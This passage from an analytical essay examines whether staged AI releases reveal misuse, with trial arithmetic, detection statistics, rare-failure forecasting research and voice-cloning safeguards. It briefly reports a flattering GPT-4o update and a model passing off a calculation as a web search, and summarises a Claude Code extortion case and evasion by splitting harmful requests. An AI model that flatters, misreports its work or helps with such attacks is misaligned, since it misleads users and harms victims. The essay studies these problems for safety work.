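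OpenAI has qualified the continuity argument. The 2025 statement describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also says that some models may be too risky for wide release, in which case OpenAI might limit them to trusted users, or release technologies that the AI develops instead of the AI itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the previous three years (Pachocki, 2026). He added that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI, and become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* referred to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

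These statements are compatible with continuous progress, since Pachocki also describes consistent gains from using more computing power. But they weaken the argument that continuous progress makes gradual release safe. If each new level brings surprises, the current system is a less reliable guide to the next one, even if the overall trend is smooth.

### The value of a trial

We can calculate the value of information for a simple case. Suppose a full release is worth 100 units to society but has a 10% chance of leading to serious misuse, which would cause 500 units of total harm. The expected value of releasing at once is then 100 − (10% × 500) = 50 units.

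Now suppose the developer first runs a trial on 1% of users, and the trial always reveals the problem if there is one. We ignore any benefits of the trial itself. If there is no problem, which has a 90% chance, the developer goes on to a full release worth 100. If there is a problem, the developer cancels the full release, and the only harm is the misuse during the trial, which is 1% of 500, or 5. The plan is worth (90% × 100) − (10% × 5) = 89.5, which is 39.5 more than a full release without a trial.

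A trial that reveals the problem only half the time has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| There is no problem, and full release follows | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| The trial reveals the problem, and the developer cancels | 5% | −5 | −0.25 |
| The trial misses the problem, and full release follows | 5% | 100 − 500 = −400 | −20 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **69.75** |

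This trial adds 19.75, half as much as a perfect trial. In general, the gain is 39.5 multiplied by the chance that the trial reveals the problem. If the developer would go ahead regardless of the result, the gain is zero.

A private test that caught the problem half the time and caused no misuse would bring the value to 70, almost the same as the 69.75 from the trial. A trial on real users is therefore worth running only if it finds problems that private tests would miss.

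Trials matter even more when the risk is higher. At a 30% chance of serious misuse, releasing at once is worth 100 − 150 = −50, so a developer without further evidence should not release. Running a perfect trial first would be worth (70% × 100) − (30% × 5) = 68.5.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a two-period model. If society can learn about harm only by using AI, and can stop using it later, it can be worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to make better decisions in the second. The model assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so 1% adoption gives a 1% chance. When society can stop using AI later, the best choice is therefore to adopt it fully or not at all, rather than run a small trial. When society can't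 reverse adoption, partial adoption can be best, because a large first step would lock in more harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues get a different result because they assume that the first users reveal more than later ones. In one version of their formula, the chance of learning about a harm is the square root of the share of users in the trial, so 1% of users gives a 10% chance and 25% gives a 50% chance. Under assumptions like these, a limited trial is worthwhile when the risk is very uncertain and the developer can still withdraw the system. In the example above, a 10% chance of revealing the problem would raise the value from 50 to only 53.95, compared with 89.5 for a trial that always reveals it.

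Developers may also be able to learn about misuse without any release. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a model in which society learns about the risks of misuse over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. Gans points out that learning in their model doesn't depend on how many people use the technology, so the prospect of learning is a reason to wait. If developers can learn about misuse from laboratory work or from incidents involving existing systems, they have less reason to expose more people to a new one.

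## What has deployment shown that earlier testing missed?

OpenAI had prepared mainly for people using GPT-3 to produce political disinformation, and was surprised when users produced medical spam and racist role-play with it. But OpenAI could perhaps have learned some of this without releasing the model.

OpenAI had listed spam among the likely malicious uses of GPT-2 sixteen months before it launched GPT-3, so this risk, at least, was known before deployment. Email providers had been filtering spam, including adverts for miracle pills, for much longer. OpenAI says that such uses "didn't feature as prominently" in its early risk assessments as influence operations did, which suggests that it had thought of at least some of them but underestimated how common they would be.

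A developer can know that a type of misuse exists without knowing how common or harmful it is. OpenAI already knew that spam existed, but it needed real users to learn how common it would be.

Even after deployment, a developer sees only the misuse it detects. OpenAI reported stopping "hundreds of actors" in almost two years, but gave no breakdown by type and no total number of users. Spam is repetitive and comes in bulk, so it is probably easier to detect than a careful propaganda campaign. The company may have found more spam than propaganda partly for that reason.

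OpenAI also learned about weaknesses in its tests from how people used GPT-3. Academic test sets often used multiple-choice questions, or prompts written in a different style from the ones people typed. They also left out some kinds of output, such as erotic writing, that OpenAI had found to correlate with misuse. OpenAI would have struggled to find that correlation without records of real use. It built new measures of toxic output and its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and used them to improve the training data for later models.

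### The pilot on longer answers

When OpenAI let a few customers generate longer text, it learned that its caps on length did little to prevent violations. The pilot is decent evidence that the caps did little against ordinary abuse, but weak evidence about propaganda, the threat OpenAI had designed them for. A propaganda team was unlikely to be among the pilot's customers. Even if the caps had stopped a few propagandists, the total number of violations would barely have changed, because most had nothing to do with propaganda. OpenAI also came to see short posts as possibly the greater risk, but it could have reached that view by studying campaigns that social networks had already exposed.

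None of these lessons required open sign-up, since OpenAI kept its waiting list for most of the period. But a fairly small number of approvals could still bring in many people OpenAI had not approved itself, because an approved developer could build an application on GPT-3 and offer it to customers. A trial among OpenAI's staff would have been much less informative.

### The DALL-E 2 preview

OpenAI was more cautious with DALL-E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI agreed and gave early access to about 400 people, including its own employees and board members, but did not let them use the images commercially.

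Brundage, then at OpenAI, told Vox that a limited release was valuable because "there's a lot you can't predict". Vox's reporter was not convinced that this justified a launch, because developers already knew about many of the problems. Brundage also said that some of OpenAI's researchers were keen to release the system because others were catching up.

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gave the first figures on 18 May. Users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of those they downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

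Confirmed violations made up less than 0.015% of the DALL-E 2 images that people downloaded or shared, or fewer than about one in 6,700. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) applied OpenAI's percentages to all 3 million images and got about 450 violations. That is an upper bound, because the percentages cover only downloaded or shared images. If those were a fifth of the total, there would have been fewer than 90 confirmed violations.

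The low rate mostly reflects the behavior of the people OpenAI had admitted, who were trusted users and could lose their accounts. It also excludes any harmful image that the automated system failed to flag, and any request that the filters blocked before it produced an image. Jang did not say what the violations were, so we can't tell whether they were mostly tasteless pictures or attempts at fraud.

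A low violation rate can also produce many violations when a system is widely used. By late September, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). If people had downloaded or shared all of those images and broken the rules as often as in May, there could have been up to 300 confirmed violations a day. The announcement gave no new violation rate, so it doesn't show whether the wider public broke the rules more often than the early users.

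### The ban on editing real faces

OpenAI had separate rules for faces that DALL-E 2 invented and for photographs of real people, and it relaxed them at different times.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rules on realistic faces |
|---|---|---|
| April | A few hundred trusted users | OpenAI asked users not to share generated faces |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | No change |
| June | Still expanding by invitation | Users could share generated faces, but could not upload real ones |
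| July | OpenAI began inviting 1 million people | No change |
| 19 September | Still by invitation | Users could upload and edit real faces |
| Later in September | Anyone who signed up | No change |

In June OpenAI told users that they could now share generated faces because of two new safety measures, as 80 Level's *You Can Now Share Realistic People Generated in DALL-E 2* reported. The system now rejected attempts to create the likeness of a public figure. It also rejected uploads of realistic faces, which OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes as a way to limit deceptive content. Both restrictions remained when the company began its much larger expansion in July, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

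OpenAI lifted the ban on uploads in September. Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) quotes its email to users, which mentions people who wanted to try out hairstyles or change the background of family photos, and a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL-E to help patients picture their results. The email also gives safety reasons. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022), OpenAI had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content and built new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

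OpenAI learned from its users, but much of what it learned was about the drawbacks of banning edits to real faces. While the ban was in place, OpenAI could count the attempts but could not see what people would have done with the edited pictures. It thought lifting the ban was safe because its filters had improved, and it could have tested those privately by hiring people to attack them. But it had to switch the feature on to find out how often people would abuse it.

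Anthropic later relaxed a restriction with much higher stakes. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system then sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had expected the original classifier to block many harmless questions, and it consulted experts on the new rules, so it didn't need to observe any misuse to see or fix the problem. The early launch mainly let people use the model for other subjects weeks or months sooner.

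### A small trial and a red team compared

OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 allows a more direct comparison between testing and use. Before launch, the company gave an early version to a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted users on Discord, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

Red-teamers had found that the system sometimes drew public figures whom the user had not named. OpenAI saw the same behaviour in the trial, where it could also measure how often public figures appeared. In more than 100,000 requests, it found about 3,500 images of them, which it put at less than 2.6%. It then made ChatGPT refuse some requests, blocked more names and added a classifier to catch public figures in finished images. It also used prompts from the trial in later tests. Many of the 3,500 images were probably harmless, since people ask for pictures of politicians for many reasons, so the figure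 measures exposure to a risk more than misuse.

The trial also revealed a weakness, missed in red-team testing, in a classifier OpenAI was building to detect sexual images. On a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, an early version scored 98.4 on a red-team set but only 63.7 on data from the trial. After OpenAI adjusted the training and improved the training data, the trial score rose to 85.1, while the red-team score barely changed, at 98.8.

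A developer with only the red-team set would have thought that the first classifier was almost finished. The classifier probably did better on that set than on ordinary requests because red-teamers try to produce obvious violations, whereas ordinary requests lead to more borderline images. For example, OpenAI found that harmless descriptions of a woman's facial expression could produce suggestive pictures.

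This is some of the best evidence that real use can reveal what red-teaming misses. But it is also evidence that a public release isn't necessary, because OpenAI learned all of it from a small trial before launch.

### What criminals and propagandists added

A small trial is less likely than a public release to catch a professional criminal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone who used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models write and run programs, to steal personal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. Claude searched for weak points, collected passwords, helped choose which data to take and analysed victims' finances to set the ransoms, which sometimes exceeded $500,000.

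Anthropic closed the accounts, built a classifier tailored to this kind of activity and added a new detection method. A red team could have established that Claude was capable of each step, but it would have had more trouble guessing how a real criminal would combine them. A record of the whole operation is useful to anyone designing a detector. A pilot with selected companies would probably have missed the case, because the criminal would not have had access.

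I think this case is a stronger argument for wide release than GPT-3's spam. But Anthropic learned the lesson only after the criminal had harmed people. It published an account of the case and shared technical details with the authorities, so other developers could learn from its evidence without repeating the experiment. At most, the lesson required one company to release a capable model.

Another case involves the threat OpenAI prepared for in 2020. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station and disguise it as the work of local journalists. The user also had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommend which staff to keep, uses that a red team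 would be unlikely to think of testing.

Anthropic first identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that had been studying the radio station. The records of the operators' use were valuable, but Anthropic needed the tip to know where to look. It then built automated detections based on how the operators behaved.

Developers also hear about problems from ordinary users. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that such reports can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. They cite the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering GPT-4o update about a week after releasing it. They add that relying on social media for these reports favours problems that spread easily online. Misuse is also harder to find this way, because the user responsible has no reason to complain and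 the victims may not know that AI was used.

Reports like Anthropic's give little evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the "most notable and novel" cases, which aren't typical. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one of these cases, in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The case shows that someone asked, but not how many others asked or whether any of them got an answer.

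Developers often need evidence from outside their own systems to judge the harm from misuse. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and it rated the operation two on a scale of influence from one to six. It rated the radio operation in Bangui four, because that material aired daily on FM radio and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic can see people preparing such campaigns on Claude, but it has to rely on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to find out whether anyone paid attention to the published material.

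## Can a small group of early users reveal misuse?

The criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations was one of its very many customers. Whether a small early-access group would include someone like that depends on how many people the developer admits and who they are.

### How many users it takes

Suppose a share p of all users misuse a system in some particular way, and the developer detects each case with probability s. A randomly chosen user then has a probability of p × s of producing a case that the developer notices. The chance that n independent users produce at least one such case is

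1 − (1 − ps)^n

because (1 − ps)^n is the chance that none of them does.

If one user in 100,000 misuses the system and the developer detects every case, a group of 10,000 testers has about a 10% chance of revealing misuse. The developer needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance, or about 600,000 if it detects half the cases.

| Share of users who misuse the system | Chance that 10,000 users reveal it, with perfect detection | The same, if the developer detects half the cases | Users needed for a 95% chance, with perfect detection |
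|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 3,000,000 |

A small trial can reveal common misuse but will often miss rare misuse. Rare misuse can involve a lot of people, since one in 100,000 is 1,000 people if the system has 100 million users. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen testers would include none of them nine times out of ten. Even if OpenAI had picked the first 400 or so DALL-E 2 users at random, there would have been only a one in three chance of their revealing something that one user in 1,000 does.

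The formula treats users as independent, so it overstates how much some trials can reveal. Ten thousand employees of one bank work under the same rules and can lose their jobs for breaking them, so a trial with them reveals less about misuse than a trial with 10,000 strangers would. The share of misusers may also be much higher a year after launch than in the first two weeks, because thousands of people can copy a working jailbreak once somebody posts it.

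### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose a developer with perfect detection finds no misuse among n users. The developer can then reject misuse rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, but lower rates remain plausible. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if the true rate were 3/n, the chance of finding no misuse would be about 5%, and at higher rates the chance would be even smaller.

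If a developer finds no misuse among 10,000 testers, the misuse rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 misusers among 100 million users. If the developer detects only half the cases, there could be up to 60,000.

Drug safety specialists use the rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a given age. A large AI trial may include few testers from a particular group. If 200 of the 10,000 testers write in Russian and the trial finds no misuse among them, the misuse rate among Russian speakers could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

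According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, readers of a drug trial that found no side effects should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. OpenAI's 2019 finding of no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2 is weak on both counts. The company had no request logs, so it had only a rough idea of s and no reliable value of n for the formula.

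Outsiders can rarely do the calculation for current models either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

The rule also shows how little some release policies require. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes staged release as publishing a smaller model first, and larger ones only if no meaningful cases of misuse are found. A developer can easily meet that condition by letting very few people use the smaller model.

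### Who the early users are

Early users probably misuse a system less often than later users will, contrary to what we have assumed so far, because developers tend to pick people they trust. An invited artist has no wish to run a phishing campaign and might not know how. A vetted security expert knows how but would be risking their career, and a paying firm would be risking its contract. The firms that Anthropic admitted to Mythos Preview had their own software to defend. Early users may also come mostly from the developer's own country and write mostly in English, while many fraudsters live elsewhere and write mostly in other languages.

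Suppose attackers are ten times rarer in the early group than among the public. Ten thousand testers then provide about as much evidence as 1,000 randomly chosen users, and a trial that finds no misuse is compatible with 300,000 attackers among 100 million users. The developer usually won't know whether the right factor is ten or a thousand. If its vetting works perfectly, the early group contains no attackers and won't reveal deliberate misuse, however large the group gets.

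Two surveys estimated what share of Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. The larger survey typically had about 25,000 respondents and had an average error of 37%, while the smaller typically had about 2,700 and had an average error of 14%. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* explains that the larger survey did not use a probability sample, so its size mostly made a wrong answer look precise. A developer that tests a model on a million invited customers could misjudge misuse for the same reason.

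A developer can correct for a difference between testers and the public if it knows how large the difference is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by weighting failures. If tax questions make up 1% of the testers' requests but will make up 5% of the public's, each new failure on a tax question counts five times. The method requires the developer to know these ratios, and the ratios must have an upper limit. A developer is unlikely to know the ratio for attackers, because nobody knows how many people intend to commit fraud with a chatbot. If the trial excludes attackers altogether, their requests would need infinite weight, which the method does not allow.

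Even a representative trial can miss attackers by chance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a rare group is absent from a test but present after launch. If each tester and each later user has a one in 100,000 chance of belonging to the group, that probability is about 90% for a test with 10,000 people followed by a launch to 100 million.

A small trial can't reveal misuse by attackers who wait for general availability. They have some reason to wait, since early accounts are few, the developer may have checked who owns them, and its staff are probably watching closely. If an attacker reveals a good method during the trial, the developer may also block it before launch. But waiting gives defenders time to fix their software, and a scammer who needs money this month may not want to wait. State-backed groups are probably more patient, and other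 attackers may use a different model instead.

An attacker who does get into the trial can hide, for example by splitting a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. In the formula, waiting lowers p and hiding lowers s. Either one makes the trial more likely to detect no misuse, even though the public is no safer.

### What different early groups can reveal

Developers can use more than one group. The Transparency Index quotes Google's stated approach, which may start with internal testing, then move to trusted outside testers and then to a small portion of its users. These groups provide different kinds of evidence, and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, provide another.

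| Early group | What it is good at revealing | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invited customers | Problems in ordinary work, including harmless requests that the safeguards block | Most deliberate misuse |
| Red-teamers | Whether a skilled and determined person can get past the safeguards | How many people will try, and what they will want |
| Bug bounty hunters | Weaknesses that a small team overlooked | Flaws that are worth more to exploit than to report |
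| A random sample of ordinary users | How common each kind of misuse is | Very rare misuse, and attackers who arrive later |

Bug bounty participants may come closest to having the skills of real attackers, since anyone good at breaking safeguards can apply. But their reports, like a red team's, show only that a weakness exists.

Some direct evidence suggests that prompts chosen to be difficult are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that had made earlier models misbehave with the random sample of old conversations that OpenAI replays with a new model. For kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared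 with 92% for the random sample.

OpenAI still needs red-teamers to look for the worst cases. It warns that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million.

Early users also have to be chosen at random to be representative. Google gives Gemini Ultra subscribers as an example of users who might get a model first, but people who pay for an expensive plan are not typical of the public. A company with 100 million users could instead give a new model to 1% of accounts, chosen by lottery. If one in 100,000 people would misuse the model in a particular way, those million users would almost certainly include at least one of them.

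The lottery would also give the model to about ten such people, which is far too many if any one of them could help cause an epidemic. A small company doesn't have this option, because it may not have a million users.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends that developers use a staged release to observe how people are likely to misuse and modify a model if its weights become public, along with external audits and red-teaming. A hosted trial can provide some evidence about misuse, but much less about modification. Users can't freely retrain a hosted model, so the developer won't see what they would do if they could remove its safeguards.

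### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Several groups of researchers have tried to get more information out of small tests. The problem, according to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), is that language models have so many users that behaviour nobody saw in development is likely to become prominent after release.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that fails 999 times might produce a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. If a tester tries each request once, most requests produce no harmful answer and look equally safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each request produces the harmful behaviour, distinguishing requests that almost never produce it from those that sometimes do.

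They then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p). They find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they can extend the line to forecast how effective the most effective request in a much larger set would be. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

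The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful output from the most effective of 90,000 requests, and 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any useful answer takes much more computation.

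Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they can estimate the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer even when it is around 1 in 10,000.

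Their results also show that a light test can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. Across 10,000 sampled replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording also mattered a great deal. A question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes had less than a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but one paraphrase had a 19% chance. None of the paraphrases was a deliberate jailbreak, so two equally unskilled users could get very different results.

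In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a model fails in ways that safety training has made rare. They compare the model before and after that training, then shift its word probabilities in the opposite direction to the training until failures become common. They use the failures sampled there to estimate the rate in the trained model. In one example, a model writing code to compare secret passwords typically made no insecure choice in 2,000 attempts, but they note that this does not mean the rate is zero. With about 1,000 labelled samples, their method can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of the reference value.

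This is impressive progress in two years, but the new methods only estimate the failure rate for a given set of requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. If people send a million harmful requests and the model answers one in 10,000, it gives 100 harmful answers. The number of harmful requests people will send, and how they will word them, depend on who the users are.

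The simple multiplication also assumes that nobody adapts. An attacker who sends the same request 10,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Someone who learns from each refusal would probably do better. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and assumed that the same kinds of requests arrive before and after launch. Their forecasts covered at most a 1,000-fold increase, but going from 10,000 testers to 100 million users is a 10,000-fold increase. Angell and colleagues did forecast risk on requests they had held back, but those requests and the ones behind the forecast were paraphrases of the same questions by the same model. Their method also needs the weights of the model being tested, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

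The choice of users may matter less for a model's own common faults. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's recent data. The average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 came mainly from the simulation, which didn't reproduce the real product closely enough, and had little to do with users. They predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times in 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2. However, they left out business accounts, temporary chats and all traffic through the API, where someone running an automated scam might well be. They also caution that the results don't show that the method would cope with a sudden change in what models can do.

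All these forecasts require someone to specify what to count. Li and colleagues put an upper bound on the chance that the next session will produce a previously unseen type of failure. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it every day and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, a practice that would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a weak guarantee, and the users were ordinary programmers rather than people trying to surprise the developer.

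### A neutral board to choose early users

If the choice of early users matters so much, perhaps the developer shouldn't make it. In the Stanford survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. They argued that developers who choose the testers themselves invite accusations of favouritism and of managing their product's image. A board could admit people from more disciplines and parts of society. Testers would also have less reason to fear that they would lose their access for publishing an embarrassing result.

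That fear is a good reason to want a board. When a tester finds a flaw and doesn't report it, the case goes undetected, so protecting testers would raise s. Admitting people from more regions and languages would also help, because finding no problems among a few dozen members of a group is very weak evidence about the whole group.

A board would do less to fix the shortage of attackers among early users. Bommasani and colleagues were thinking mainly of auditors, and they concede that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. A board acting in the public interest could not reasonably reserve places for fraudsters, and most applicants will be researchers with good references. The board could do more by requiring the developer to fill some places by lottery from ordinary accounts, but the 2021 proposal doesn't include this, and it would be unwise for the most dangerous abilities.

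Speed would also be a problem. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra to paying customers only a few days after its first outside users got access, so a committee that needed a month to agree on a list of early users would have to delay the launch or miss it. Choosing a standing pool of testers in advance would largely solve this.

The Stanford proposal also covers only who gets early access, so the board could not stop a developer from reading its testers' findings and expanding access anyway. *How to design an AI ethics board* considers a body with a wider role, which could write a company's rules on staged release and review individual launches. Its effect would depend partly on whether its decisions were binding.

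## How have voice cloning and realistic video been held back?

When a developer releases a system that clones voices or makes realistic video, the people most at risk are usually those it imitates and those the imitations deceive, rather than its users. Sony AI's *Not My Voice* identifies five recurring patterns in incidents involving speech generators: clones of voice actors, consumer fraud, large-scale swatting (hoax emergency calls that send armed police to somebody's home), imitations of the dead, and fake audio of politicians. Many of these victims will never find out which system generated the audio.

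Misuse of voice cloning is hard to see in a developer's logs. A request to read "I've had an accident, please send money" in a young woman's voice could come from a fraudster or from someone writing a radio play. The difference is whether the woman agreed to have her voice cloned and whether the listener knows the voice is fake, and neither fact appears in the request.

An attacker also needs little material from the victim. Microsoft's VALL-E could imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio, and Meta's Voicebox from two. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamBooth, a 2022 technique, could teach an image generator someone's face from three to five photographs. Some newer video generators can start from a single photograph.

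### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It can imitate a speaker from 15 seconds of audio, but OpenAI first sold the technology without that function. The company hired professional actors and used their voices for ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023, then offered developers six preset voices that November. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes these as limited releases. It also says the company had been demonstrating the prototype to policymakers since the summer of 2023 as part of its "iterative deployment framework".

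In late 2023 OpenAI began letting a few partners clone voices. Doctors at one partner, a health system in Rhode Island, used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Other partners made reading material for children or translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) announced the test and set out its rules. Partners had to get explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio so it could trace recordings back to Voice Engine, and it monitored how partners used the system.

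The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to admit up to 100 developers through an application process, but had shared the model with only about 10 when it announced the preview. OpenAI said it had scaled back after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. The evidence that changed the release therefore came from people OpenAI had consulted, not from observed misuse of the system.

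OpenAI published a good deal about what its partners had built but nothing about attempted misuse. The test involved around ten trusted partners working under contract, so there was probably little misuse to find. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that the test wasn't needed to understand the risks, because criminals were already imitating children's voices to get money from their parents. Fortune (2024) noted that authorities in New Hampshire were also investigating robocalls that had imitated President Biden just before the state's primary.

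I think this objection is right about whether misuse exists, but a partner test could still have shown whether businesses obtain consent when a contract requires it, and how often OpenAI's monitoring catches those that don't. OpenAI hasn't published results on either.

OpenAI named two conditions for broad release, which is more than it had done with GPT-2. It said any widely available cloning service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should have a "no-go voice list" that blocks imitations of prominent people. But it didn't say how accurate either check had to be, so an outsider couldn't tell when the company had met its conditions.

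### From Voice Engine to Custom Voices

OpenAI kept to preset voices for some time. It restricted GPT-4o, a later model that produces speech directly, to a selection of actors' voices. In March 2025, *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) announced a new speech model with the same limit, and said OpenAI was exploring ways for developers to use their own voices. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o's audio abilities appeared to have replaced Voice Engine by then.

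Cloning returned as a business product called Custom Voices. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" for eligible customers, who still had to go through OpenAI's sales team. This was still the case in autumn 2026. An approved organisation can make at most 20 voices. Each requires a sample of the voice and a second recording in which the same speaker reads a set sentence giving OpenAI consent to make a synthetic model of it. The system rejects any departure from the script and any sample whose speaker doesn't match.

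The set sentence is a sensible safeguard. Hardly anyone has recorded themselves saying those words, so a customer can't just upload a clip of somebody's podcast. It may not stop a fraudster who uses a different cloning tool to make the victim's voice say them. A check that compares the two recordings would find a match, so OpenAI would have to recognise that the consent recording was synthetic. Vetting customers gives some protection against this, which may be why OpenAI still does it.

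OpenAI now also lets every API customer create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. This requires no recording or consent, though the rules forbid asking for a named person. A description is much less useful to an impersonator than a recording, so OpenAI requires an application only for the function that uses recordings.

OpenAI met the first of its 2024 conditions, at least in part. Its developer guide describes the consent check in detail but doesn't describe a list of forbidden voices. The delay therefore seems to have given the company time to build one real safeguard, but I see little sign that the public learned about misuse from it.

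The delay also probably did not give the rest of society much time to prepare. OpenAI urged banks to stop using voices as proof of identity, and called for public education and better ways to trace the origin of recordings. These were good suggestions, but start-ups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI made them, so banks needed to change their security without waiting for Voice Engine's general release.

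### Microsoft's VALL-E and Meta's Voicebox

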